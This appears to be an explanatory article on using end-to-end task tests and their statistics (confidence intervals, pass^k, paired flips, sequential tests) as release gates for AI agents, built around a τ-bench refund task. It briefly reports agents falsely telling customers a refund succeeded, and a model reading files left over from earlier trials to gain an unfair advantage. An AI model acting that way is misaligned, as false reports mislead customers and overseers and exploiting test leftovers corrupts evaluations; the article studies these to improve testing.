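# End-to-end task completion tests as a release gate for AI agents, and what a success rate cannot show

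## How an end-to-end test of an agent works and how it decides a release

An end-to-end test of an AI agent gives the agent a whole task and checks whether it reached the goal, regardless of how it got there. Companies that build agents for customer service or programming run dozens or thousands of these tests. They use the success rate, the share of trials that pass, to help decide whether to release a new version to users and whether it beats the last one. The method is older than agents. Bender (2016), in *Testing on the Toilet*, a series of short testing notes from Google, described testing ordinary software from one end to the other and treating everything in between as a black box.

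"Agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI's definition stresses independence, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process and choice of tools. For testing, an agent can be defined more simply as a language model together with its scaffold, the software that lets the model call tools and act over many steps. An end-to-end test measures the two together, so a drop in the score may come from the model, the scaffold, or how they interact.

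### The parts of a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide that Anthropic published in January 2026, provides a usable set of terms. A task is one test case, with a starting state, an instruction and a rule for success. A trial is one attempt at a task. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, testers usually run several trials per task. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and tool reply.

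The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, not the end of the transcript. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A grader decides whether the trial passed. Code makes the cheapest and most repeatable grader, though it tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected form. A language model in the same role, an LLM judge, copes better with open-ended work but varies between runs and needs checking against human verdicts. People are the standard for both, and they are slow and expensive. Around all this sits the test harness, the software that sets up the environment, runs the trials and collects the grades. (Anthropic also uses "harness" for the scaffold, which invites confusion.)

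### A refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tasks that many later tests copy or extend. Its retail half simulates a shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one of the 115 retail tasks, a customer wants a refund for a water bottle.

1. The test harness loads a fresh copy of the shop's database. In it Mei Davis has received an order that includes a steel water bottle at $54.04. The reset matters. In some of its own tests Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading files left over from earlier trials.
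2. A second language model plays the customer. Its instruction, which the agent never sees, is to return the bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both sums. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.
3. The agent has the shop's written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. It must identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode. It must notice that the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, list the details of the return, wait for an explicit yes, and only then call the return tool.
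4. The simulated customer ends the conversation, or the harness stops it after 30 actions by the agent.
5. The grader, a few lines of code, compares the final database with the one that the correct return would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for the two sums.

The grade is a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

An agent that makes the right return but never mentions $41.64 scores zero. So does one that quotes both sums and exchanges the chair.

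This only works if each task has exactly one correct end state. To ensure that, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 agent, looked at the tasks with few or no passes, and rewrote instructions until they found no ambiguity left. The simulated customer remains a weakness. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the first set, reports an error rate of 40% for the retail customer and a critical error rate of 12%. In its new telecom domain, the simulated customer has its own tools, such as an airplane mode switch on a mock phone, so its replies depend on the state of the phone. The error rate there was 16%, and the critical error rate was 6%.

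A team can attach more graders to the same task. In an illustrative refund example from Anthropic, code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Other checks confirm that the agent made a call to verify the customer's identity, refunded at most $100 and took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge rates whether the agent showed empathy. The team then either requires every check to pass or adds up weighted scores.

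The database checks give no credit for the agent's closing message, because agents sometimes claim success when they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 published τ²-bench trials from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one trial, the agent told a customer that a refund of $686 had gone to her card, but the database had no record of it. Of the 1,730 failed trials, such false successes made up 45% in the airline domain and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the customer could check the phone. These percentages are approximate because Advani sorted the closing messages with text patterns, which agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. Even so, a grader that relied on the closing message would have passed hundreds of retail trials in which the customer's request was not fulfilled.

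### Component tests, and an argument from 2015

A component test checks one part of a system instead of the whole. GitHub's *Measuring what matters* describes one for the company's MCP server, which gives language models a list of tools for working with code repositories. Each test case contains a plain-language request, the tool the model should call, and the arguments it should supply. GitHub sends the request and the list of tools to a model and records the call the model returns.

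In GitHub's illustration, a model receives ten requests for each of two similar tools, `list_issues` and `search_issues`. It handles all the listing requests correctly but also calls `list_issues` for three of the ten searches. Recall for `search_issues` is 7/10, or 0.7, and precision for `list_issues` is 10/13, or 0.77. A table of expected against actual calls shows which two tools the model mixes up, so the developer can reword their descriptions. A failed end-to-end test never shows what to fix that directly. But GitHub's pipeline covered only single calls. A model could choose the right tool for every isolated request in the water-bottle task and still promise the customer both a return and an exchange.

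Software engineers were arguing about end-to-end tests long before AI agents. In *Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests*, a post on Google's testing blog, Wacker (2015) agreed that these tests simulate real users better than smaller tests do, but argued that their drawbacks quickly outweigh this advantage. He describes a team, based on a composite of real ones, that is building an online document editor and requires 90% of its end-to-end tests to pass. The day before the deadline, only 5% pass, because sign-in is broken and almost every test signs in a user. Two days later the rate reaches 54%. It stays there for three days while developers work out whether a document-saving bug is in the frontend or the backend, find it, and check in a bad fix. Then hardware fails in the test lab and the rate drops to 1%. A week after the deadline, the rate is 89.54%, which the team rounds up to 90%.

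The tests in this story caught real bugs before they reached customers. Wacker's complaint was about the feedback they gave developers, who need it to be fast, reliable and specific about where the fault lies. Small tests provide that kind of feedback, and a unit test that takes a tenth of a second is considered slow. Wacker passed on Google's rule of thumb for a first guess, which is 70% unit tests, 20% tests of a few units together and 10% end-to-end tests. Engineers call this shape the testing pyramid. Bender advised setting aside at least a week per quarter to keep each end-to-end test stable.

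For agents, the point about reliability is weaker. Wacker could promise that good practice removes random failures from unit tests entirely, but a component test that calls a language model inherits the model's variation. The argument for testing the whole system is also stronger. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that an agent's correctness often depends on how tools, memory, outside services and side effects combine over a full task, and no test of one part exercises that combination.

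*Test Pyramid*, an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, bases the pyramid on the assumption that broad tests are expensive, slow and brittle. A team whose broad tests are fast, reliable and easy to modify doesn't need narrow ones. Agent tests seldom have all three qualities. One trial of a retail task cost Yao and colleagues 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. They estimated that a single run through the retail tasks cost around $200, although their own unit prices give about $70. Either amount is affordable once, but it adds up when a team wants five trials per task after every change.

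Of the complaints about end-to-end tests, the difficulty of locating a fault is the one that still fully applies to agents. A failed refund task produces only a score of zero and a long transcript. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) surveyed products for evaluating agents and found several that supported acceptance tests, which run the complete system, but not yet structural tests, which examine the implementation. A team that relies on such products ends up with the inverted pyramid that Wacker warned against, even if it didn't intend to.

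### Gates and comparisons

Teams use the success rate in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is as a release gate, a rule that uses test results to decide whether to release, hold or reject a version. The other is to compare a new version with the old one after a change to the model, the prompt or a tool.

The crudest gate is a single threshold, like the 90% in Wacker's story. *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposed framework for regression testing of agents, replaces it with a rule that has three results. Write $V$ for the verdict on the whole test suite and $C$ for coverage, a measure of how much the tests exercised:

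$$
G = \begin{cases}
\text{deploy} & \text{if } V = \text{pass and } C \ge C_{\min}\\
\text{block} & \text{if } V = \text{fail}\\
\text{manual review} & \text{if } V = \text{inconclusive or } C < C_{\min}
\end{cases}
$$

The third line is the useful one because it refers an inconclusive batch of trials to a person, whereas a threshold alone would force a yes or a no.

A second refinement is to stop averaging results when success on one kind of task cannot make up for failure on another. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, requires a 100% pass rate for rules on safety, on authority and on when the agent must abstain, and a lower rate, such as 95%, for ordinary quality. A case passes only if all of its three to five trials pass, and the method reports results for each scenario, never only as a total. A total can hide serious failures, since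 the shop's agent could pass 97% of all tasks while failing every one in which a stranger asks for somebody else's refund.

Around the time OpenAI's o1-preview was a new option in Copilot, GitHub's Copilot team ran more than 4,000 offline tests, most of them automatically, before making any change to its production environment. For one group of tests, the team kept about 100 code repositories in working order, broke them on purpose, and checked whether a candidate model could edit the code until the repository's own tests passed again. It also reran its tests every day on the models already in production. The final decision required judgment. A model that does poorly on every measure is easy to reject, but users might accept more of a candidate's suggestions even though it responds more slowly, and somebody has to weigh that trade-off.

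*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) lists the model, the prompt, the scaffold, the tools and the execution environment as things that can change, and a change to any of them calls for another round of tests to compare the new version with the old. Intuition about whether a change will help is a poor substitute for these tests. *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how GitHub replaced its code-review agent's search tools with better-maintained ones that another product already used. The team expected a straightforward improvement, but its benchmarks showed a decline.

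Two success rates make a thin comparison, since they can match while the versions differ. *AgentDevel* (2026), which treats improvement of an agent as a series of release candidates, looks at flips. With $p_t(x) = 1$ if version $t$ passes task $x$ and 0 if it fails, the two sets of interest are

$$
\text{P2F} = \{x : p_t(x) = 1,\ p_{t+1}(x) = 0\}, \qquad
\text{F2P} = \{x : p_t(x) = 0,\ p_{t+1}(x) = 1\}.
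$$

The pass-to-fail set (P2F) contains the regressions, which are tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails, and the fail-to-pass set (F2P) contains the fixes. If both versions pass 80 tasks out of 100, both sets may be empty, or the new version may have fixed ten tasks and broken ten others, perhaps including every refund task.

The meaning of a success rate also depends on the kind of suite. Anthropic separates capability suites from regression suites. A capability suite collects tasks that the agent still struggles with, so its pass rate should start low, with room to improve. A regression suite collects tasks the agent could already do, so its rate should stay near 100%, and any drop signals a fault. A rate of 60% would be healthy for a new capability suite but alarming for a regression suite. A high release threshold therefore belongs on the regression suite, because a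 team that demands 95% on its capability tasks will either never release or fill the suite with easy ones.

Once an agent passes a capability task dependably, the task can move to the regression suite, where it checks that the agent can still do it. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* sets the rule that teams add regression cases and never remove them. The suite therefore costs more to run as it grows, and *Evaluating More with Less* addresses this by testing fourteen strategies for picking a subset of tasks without running the agent first.

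A capability suite can also become too easy while it is still in use. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generated harder tasks for the three domains of τ²-bench, with more varied combinations of tools. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original tasks and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. Scores as close to the maximum as the original ones can still reveal a breakage, but they are a poor measure of what the agent can do.

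### The case for the black box

With so much against them, end-to-end tests need a positive argument, and they have a good one.

End-to-end tests measure whether people get what they want. Mei Davis wants $54.04 back, and the grader checks whether the shop's records show the return. Accuracy in choosing tools is a proxy for that, and a team can improve it without producing one more refund. When GitHub swapped search tools, engineers had good reason to think the new tools were better, but the agent did worse with them.

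End-to-end tests also remain usable after a redesign. A test of the retrieval step becomes useless when that step is replaced, and agent builders often replace such steps. A reader commenting on Wacker's post in 2015 made the general point that unit tests can get in the way of restructuring code, because many of them break even when the new code is right, while end-to-end tests will probably keep working. Because end-to-end tests don't depend on an agent's internal design, a team can also run one set of tasks on agents that are built differently. GitHub did this to compare its own scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, holding the model and the tasks fixed. A black-box test works even on an agent whose model belongs to another company and can't be inspected.

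An end-to-end test lets the agent choose its own route to the result. In the refund task, the agent may find the customer by email or by postcode, and may look up the price of the chair before or after that of the pet bed. Keren and colleagues state the principle for τ-bench: many different sequences of actions may be correct, as long as they lead to the target state. Anthropic tried checking for particular tool calls in a particular order and found such tests too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers had not foreseen. Whether the route should also be graded is disputed, and some orders do matter, such as verifying identity before opening a record. The agent must still reach the target state, however. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a τ²-bench task because it found a loophole in the airline policy and got the customer a better result than the designers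 had planned.

### What the number leaves open

A success rate from a well-built suite, with clean resets and a grader that reads the database, still leaves five questions unanswered.

1. Is the difference real? GitHub ran each pairing of agent and model at least five times on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and for nearly every model the gap between scaffolds fell within the spread from run to run. A team that ran each pairing once would probably have announced a winner.
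2. Does the result repeat? A rate of 75% may come from an agent that always passes three quarters of its tasks, or from one that passes every task three times out of four. The measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials passes, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do, tell these apart.
3. Was the task truly done? The τ-bench grader looks for "54.04" and "41.64" anywhere in the agent's messages, and an agent that attached each sum to the wrong option would satisfy it.
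4. Was it done properly? Yao and colleagues call a pass a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for success, since an agent can issue the return without waiting for the customer's yes, break the shop's policy, and leave the database exactly as expected.
5. Why did the failures fail? The zero looks the same whether the agent misread a price, forgot the rule of one return or exchange per order, or dealt with a simulated customer who garbled her own request.

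## What the statistics of a success rate allow

We need statistics to judge whether a difference between two versions is real and whether a pass will repeat. The simplest model treats each trial as the toss of a biased coin. The agent passes with a fixed but unknown probability $p$, and the success rate over $n$ trials estimates it. Miller (2024) brought this kind of reasoning to language models from the experimental sciences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* proposes treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, and reporting a standard error with every score.

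### What 100 tasks can establish

Suppose the shop's agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, with one trial of each. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, runs from about 72% to 88%. The Wilson interval, a refinement that *AgentAssay* uses for its verdicts, runs from 71% to 87%. By either calculation, this score could plausibly have come from an agent with a true success rate of 73% or from one with a true rate of 86%.

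The choice of interval matters more near 100%, where a regression suite is supposed to stay. For an agent that passes 20 tasks out of 20, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Miller considers the simple formula good enough for tests with many questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a position paper whose title warns against using that formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks, which is far fewer.

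When a suite has no failures, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-f)^n$, which is 5% when $f \approx 3/n$. So 300 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1%, or 100 botched refunds a month for an agent that handles 10,000. Under the safety rules of *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, even five clean trials of one case are compatible with a failure rate of 45%, by the exact formula.

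Detecting a decline takes more trials than most people would guess. The team first chooses a false-alarm rate, conventionally 5%, and a power, which is the chance of catching a decline of a given size, conventionally 80%. For two versions with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each with its own independent trials, the standard formula is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

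The conventional choices make the first factor $(1.96+0.84)^2 \approx 7.85$.

| Fall in the true success rate | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 59 |
| 90% to 80% | 197 |
| 90% to 85% | 683 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,839 |

This supports Anthropic's advice to start small, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. It also means a mature agent's success rate can fall two points per release for a long time before a suite of ordinary size clearly shows the decline.

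One retail trial cost Yao and colleagues 61 cents, so 683 trials of each version would cost about $830 in total, which is affordable. But the formula assumes that the trials are independent, and the retail suite has only 115 tasks, so running 683 trials would mean repeating tasks.

### What repeated trials add

Running all 115 tasks six times produces 690 trials, but they are not 690 independent tests of how the agent will handle the next customer. If the agent can't process a refund to a gift card, all six trials of the gift-card task will reveal the same weakness.

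Miller separates the two sources of variance. Let $x$ be a task's own pass probability, which differs from task to task, let $\sigma^2$ be the coin-toss variance within a task, and let $K$ be the number of trials per task. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Extra trials per task shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. Two trials per task cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

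A team that pools repeated trials as though each were a separate task will report an interval that is too narrow. With five trials per task, it is too narrow by a factor of 1.53 under Miller's assumptions. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran 15 tasks five times each, reports that in practice intervals computed over attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower than those that account for the grouping of attempts by task.

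The size of the effect depends on how strongly the results of repeated trials of one task are correlated. *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of tests for office agents in simulated workspaces, measured a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. With correlation $\rho$, $K$ trials of one task give as much information as $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ trials of different tasks. At 0.48, five trials of one task are equivalent to 1.7 trials of different tasks, and an unlimited number are equivalent to 2.1.

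*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends averaging each task's trials, then treating the task as the unit of analysis. *ClawsBench* follows this with a bootstrap, which draws whole tasks at random with replacement, recomputes the success rate, and repeats this many times to measure how much the rate varies.

Tasks can resemble each other too. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for this. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming agents in a game engine, looked for the same effect among tasks set in the same place and found essentially none. A team whose refund tasks are all variations on one customer's order should check whether the effect appears in its own results.

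There is a dispute about when the unseen population matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from rerunning a model on the same questions, from data noise, which comes from having drawn these questions rather than others. The paper accepts ignoring data noise only when the specific questions are what matters, as in a driving theory test with a published question list, and treats this as an exception. The exception is more common in release gates, because a regression suite is largely a list of particular things the agent must still be able to do. Every extra trial counts in full toward showing whether the agent can still do them, but not toward predicting the share of next month's customers who will get what they asked for, because rerunning the same tasks does not reduce data noise.

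Miller advises against trying to remove the variation by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick its most probable next word. In an example with true-or-false questions, every question that the model got right more than half the time becomes a certain pass and every other question a certain failure. This eliminates the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same agents ten times each and found that zero temperature doesn't make them repeatable.

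### One success in k, or k out of k

Repeated trials are indispensable for measuring consistency. If a task has pass probability $p$ and its trials are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$ and all $k$ pass with probability $p^k$. So for that task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

and the figure for a suite is the average over its tasks.

These formulas distinguish between two kinds of agent that both average 75%. If an agent always passes the same 75 tasks out of 100, its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 75%, and developers can list the 25 tasks it fails and either fix the failures or route those tasks to a person. An agent that passes every task three times in four has a pass@3 of $1-0.25^3$, or 98%, and a pass^3 of $0.75^3$, or 42%. It will eventually fail every kind of customer.

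Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which has a 42% chance of passing all three of three trials (pass^3). For a suite that averages 75%, 42% is the lowest possible pass^3. If $p$ is the success rate on each task, the average of $p^k$ over tasks is never lower than the $k$-th power of the average $p$, and it is higher whenever tasks differ in difficulty. The suite's pass^3 can be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so a team has to measure it and can't calculate it from the average.

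The measurement has a small trap. If a task passed $c$ times in $m$ trials, the obvious estimate of pass^k is $(c/m)^k$, but on average this comes out too high. The unbiased method counts the ways of choosing $k$ of the $m$ trials and asks what share of these choices contain only passes, or at least one. Bjarnason and colleagues use this method. For a single task it gives the two estimates below, and the suite's figures are their averages over all tasks:

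$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

If a task passes in seven of ten trials, there are 120 ways to choose three of those trials. Of these, 35 contain only passes, so pass^3 is 29%, whereas the naive estimate, 0.7³, is 34%. Only one contains no passes, so pass@3 is 99%.

Real agents lie between the two extremes. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a success rate of 34.4% for one agent based on the model DeepSWE-preview. Its pass@5, the chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the chance of solving it all five times, was 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. So this agent solves some tasks almost every time, others almost never, and a large group on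 some attempts but not others.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers expect to be dependable. Pass@k is useful only if someone can also recognize the successful attempt. A refund agent gets one attempt, and a failed one may already have changed the shop's records.

 A refund agent gets one attempt, and a failed one may already have changed the shop's records.

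### Comparing versions by their flips

Flips can also be tested for significance. Suppose the old and new versions of the shop's agent each pass 80 of 100 tasks. Both versions pass the same 72 tasks and fail the same 12, while the new version fixes eight and breaks another eight.

McNemar's test uses only the flips. If neither version is better overall, a flip is as likely to be a fix as a break. The p-value is the chance that tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. Eight fixes and eight breaks give a p-value of 1. A worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has eight fixes and one break among 20 cases, which gives a p-value of 0.039. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) reports six flips among 43 tasks, all in the same direction, with a p-value of 0.031. Five flips in the same direction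 would give 0.063, so a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six flips to reach significance.

Pairing results by task makes a comparison between two versions much more sensitive without requiring extra runs. Suppose the old version passes 90 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 84, and the only results that change are six tasks that go from pass to fail. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.031, while treating the two scores as unrelated samples gives about 0.2. With the 84 tasks of *OpenGameEval* and 16 attempts at each, a paired comparison can typically detect a difference of 9.2 percentage points at 80% power, while an unpaired one needs a difference of 18.3 points.

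Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the paired difference is about $p(1-p)$, roughly half that of an unpaired comparison. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would then take about 340 tasks instead of 683. At a success rate of 80%, this variance also implies about 16 in every 100 tasks changing outcome when the totals are equal, so the eight fixes and eight breaks above are ordinary.

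Pairing and repetition work well together. Miller's planning formula for a paired comparison is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\omega^2$ is the variance, across tasks, of the gap between the two versions' pass probabilities. Miller's worked example sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers its answer for a three-point difference from 969 questions to 727. With the corrected value and the evenly spread difficulties from before, 100 tasks with one trial each can detect a difference of 18 points, and five trials each bring that down to 11.

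A flip is weaker evidence about a single task than it looks. *After the Fix* (2026) notes that two independent runs of the same version disagree on a task with probability $2p(1-p)$. For the agent that passes every task three times in four, this means an average of 37.5 flips per 100 tasks even if nothing changed. About 19 of them would appear as "regressions" in *AgentDevel*'s pass-to-fail set, which is computed from one trial per version. Running the old version twice and counting the flips shows how many to expect from chance. New trials of the pass-to-fail tasks on both versions then help separate real regressions from chance.

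The concern with flips predates agents. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all samples that the old model classifies correctly and the new model gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by only the samples the old model got right. If the old model passes 80 of 100 samples and the new model fails eight of those 80, the rate is 8% by the first definition and 10% by the second. Among the language model updates that *MUSCLE* (2024) examined, those with the smallest gains had the most negative flips. Comparing totals is also least informative for these updates.

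McNemar's test checks whether one version is better overall, so it can miss changes that cancel out across cases. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical agents, simulated a change that raised the probability of success by ten points in some cases and lowered it by ten points in others, leaving neither version better overall. The test flagged the change in at most 5.2% of simulations, about as often as it would flag a change when there was none.

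Testing each task type separately can reveal changes that cancel out over the whole suite. Suppose the eight broken tasks are all refunds and the eight fixed ones are all exchanges. The p-value is 1 for the whole suite but 0.008 for refunds. However, running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Across 20 slices tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the slices are independent. Holm's correction, which *AgentAssay* uses, compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, then relaxes the threshold step by step for the rest. With this correction, the refund result would be significant if the team tested six task types, but not if it tested seven. In *After the Fix*, one comparison has a p-value of 0.025 when corrected within its own group and 0.075 when corrected across all 24 comparisons. The team should therefore choose a small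 number of slices before it sees the results.

Slices are also small. If the agent passes 17 of 20 refund tasks, the confidence interval for its refund success rate runs from 64% to 95%. Tasks that flip from passing to failing can show that something broke in a slice that size, but the slice's success rate is nearly useless as a measurement.

McNemar's test can also compare consistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as solved only if every run passes, then applies the test to the tasks that are solved in one setting but not the other. This is probably the more relevant comparison for a refund agent.

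### A gate with three verdicts

A confidence interval converts directly into a gate. *AgentAssay* sets a required rate $\theta$ and computes the Wilson interval for the observed one:

$$V = \begin{cases}
\text{pass} & \text{if the lower limit} \ge \theta\\
\text{fail} & \text{if the upper limit} < \theta\\
\text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}$$

With a required rate of 85%, an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials gets an inconclusive verdict because its interval, 79% to 96%, includes the required rate. At 90 of 100, the interval is 83% to 94%, still inconclusive. At 180 of 200, the lower limit is just above 85%, so the agent passes. A plain threshold would have passed it at 50 trials, perhaps correctly, but on weak evidence.

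*AgentAssay* has a separate rule for comparing two versions. The verdict is a fail only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least $\delta$, the smallest drop the team cares about. It is a pass if the drop is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop of $\delta$. Any other result is inconclusive.

Requiring a minimum drop keeps a team from blocking a release over a trivial decline, but it also makes the rule miss more real drops than the paper's proof accounts for. If the true drop is exactly $\delta$, the observed drop will fall short of $\delta$ about half the time, however many trials the team runs. The rule therefore catches such a drop only about 50% of the time, not the 90% given in the paper for its usual settings. A team that wants to catch ten-point drops reliably needs to set $\delta$ well below ten points.

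*AgentAssay* applies these verdicts to each scenario and then combines them. The suite fails if any scenario fails, passes if every scenario passes, and is otherwise inconclusive. This prevents a good average from hiding a broken refund process, but it also makes inconclusive suites common, since one undecided scenario is enough to prevent a pass.

### Stopping early

If an agent fails its first ten trials, there is no need to run another 190. But running an ordinary significance test after every batch, and stopping as soon as the result is significant, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19% for ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level.

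Sequential tests are designed for checking results repeatedly as they come in. *AgentAssay* adopts the oldest of them, the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. The test keeps a running score that compares two hypotheses, such as a true success rate of 90% and one that has fallen to 80%. Each successful run adds $\ln(0.8/0.9)$, or −0.118, and each failed run adds $\ln(0.2/0.1)$, or +0.693. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, testing stops with a pass when the score reaches −2.25 and with a fail when it reaches +2.89. Starting from zero, 20 successful runs in a row are enough for a pass, and five failed runs in a row are enough for a fail.

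*AgentAssay* gives the average length of this test as 52 trials for a sound agent and 34 for one that has fallen to 80%, but its own formulas give about 54 in both cases. A fixed-length test would need roughly twice as many, about 100, to check one version against a 90% bar. The test takes longest, about 80 trials on average, when the true rate is around 85% and neither hypothesis fits. *AgentAssay* suggests capping routine checks at 30 trials per scenario, so many tests would reach the cap before a decision and end as inconclusive.

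Wald's test compares a version with a fixed bar, so it treats the bar as known. But if the 90% comes from 100 trials of the old version, the old version's true success rate could be anywhere from 83% to 94%. Confidence sequences are more flexible. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as intervals that remain valid at every point in a run, so a team can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

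How much of a test suite a team can skip depends heavily on the suite. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed public results in many random orders to find how early a partial run supports the ranking from the complete run. Huang's rule could accept a comparison, reject it or leave it unresolved, and it required the partial run to cover each group of tasks, such as each code repository, in rough proportion. A partial run was sufficient if wrong decisions stayed below 5% and no more than 25% of comparisons remained unresolved. AppWorld, a set of tasks in which agents operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks. τ-bench needed 25%, though that result is based on only six pairs of systems. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and 93.64% of its comparisons were still unresolved after a quarter of the tasks.

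Some of that indecision is appropriate, because in Huang's main setting one system counts as better if it scores higher on the full set, even by a single task. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of programming tasks, even 95% of the tasks weren't enough to determine which system was better, but 55% were enough to determine whether one led by more than five points.

Running the cheapest tasks first worked badly. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the full cost, but never covered all the domains in proportion. When a decision had to be made from those tasks, the rule wrongly rejected the better system in four of the five cases where that system was ahead by more than five points.

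### AgentAssay's costs and its experiment

*AgentAssay* justifies its approach by the cost of repeated trials. It estimates that detecting a ten-point regression takes about 100 trials per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000.

The estimate of 100 trials per scenario is too low for comparing two versions, though it would be about right for testing a single version against a fixed bar. In a worked example with a 90% baseline, a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, the paper cites its own general formula for a figure of 109 trials, but that formula yields 190. Its formula for regressions, which matches the standard one, yields 215 per version. With 215 trials per scenario, the new version alone would need 10,750 runs, costing roughly $54,000 to $161,000. The correction strengthens the paper's argument that teams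 need something cheaper.

*AgentAssay* proposes turning each trial's transcript into a fingerprint of 14 numbers instead of reducing the trial to pass or fail. The numbers cover features such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was and whether it recovered from errors. The paper then compares the fingerprints of two versions of the agent with Hotelling's $T^2$, which extends the t-test from one average to several at once.

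The experiments consisted of 7,605 trials with five models in three settings (online shopping, customer support and writing code) and cost $227. In the headline result, fingerprints had a detection power of 86%, while pass/fail testing had 0%.

Power normally means the share of real regressions that a test catches, but this experiment contained no known regressions, such as a damaged prompt or a removed tool. The pass rate was 100% for every model in every setting, and the paper lists experiments with deliberately introduced regressions as still "in preparation". The 0% for pass/fail testing is therefore the correct result, because the pass rate did not decline. The 86% is the share of comparisons in which the fingerprint test reported some difference in behavior. A test that reported a difference every time would have scored 100%, so without a known change to check against, this figure cannot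 separate sensitivity from false alarms.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper reports the same statistical power as 86% in one place and 79% in another. Repeating a 100-trial check 25 times for each of ten pairings of model and setting would take 25,000 trials, over three times the reported total, so many repetitions must have reused trials. The trials were also very short, averaging 112 tokens (word fragments) for GPT-5.2, so they are hardly comparable to a refund conversation.

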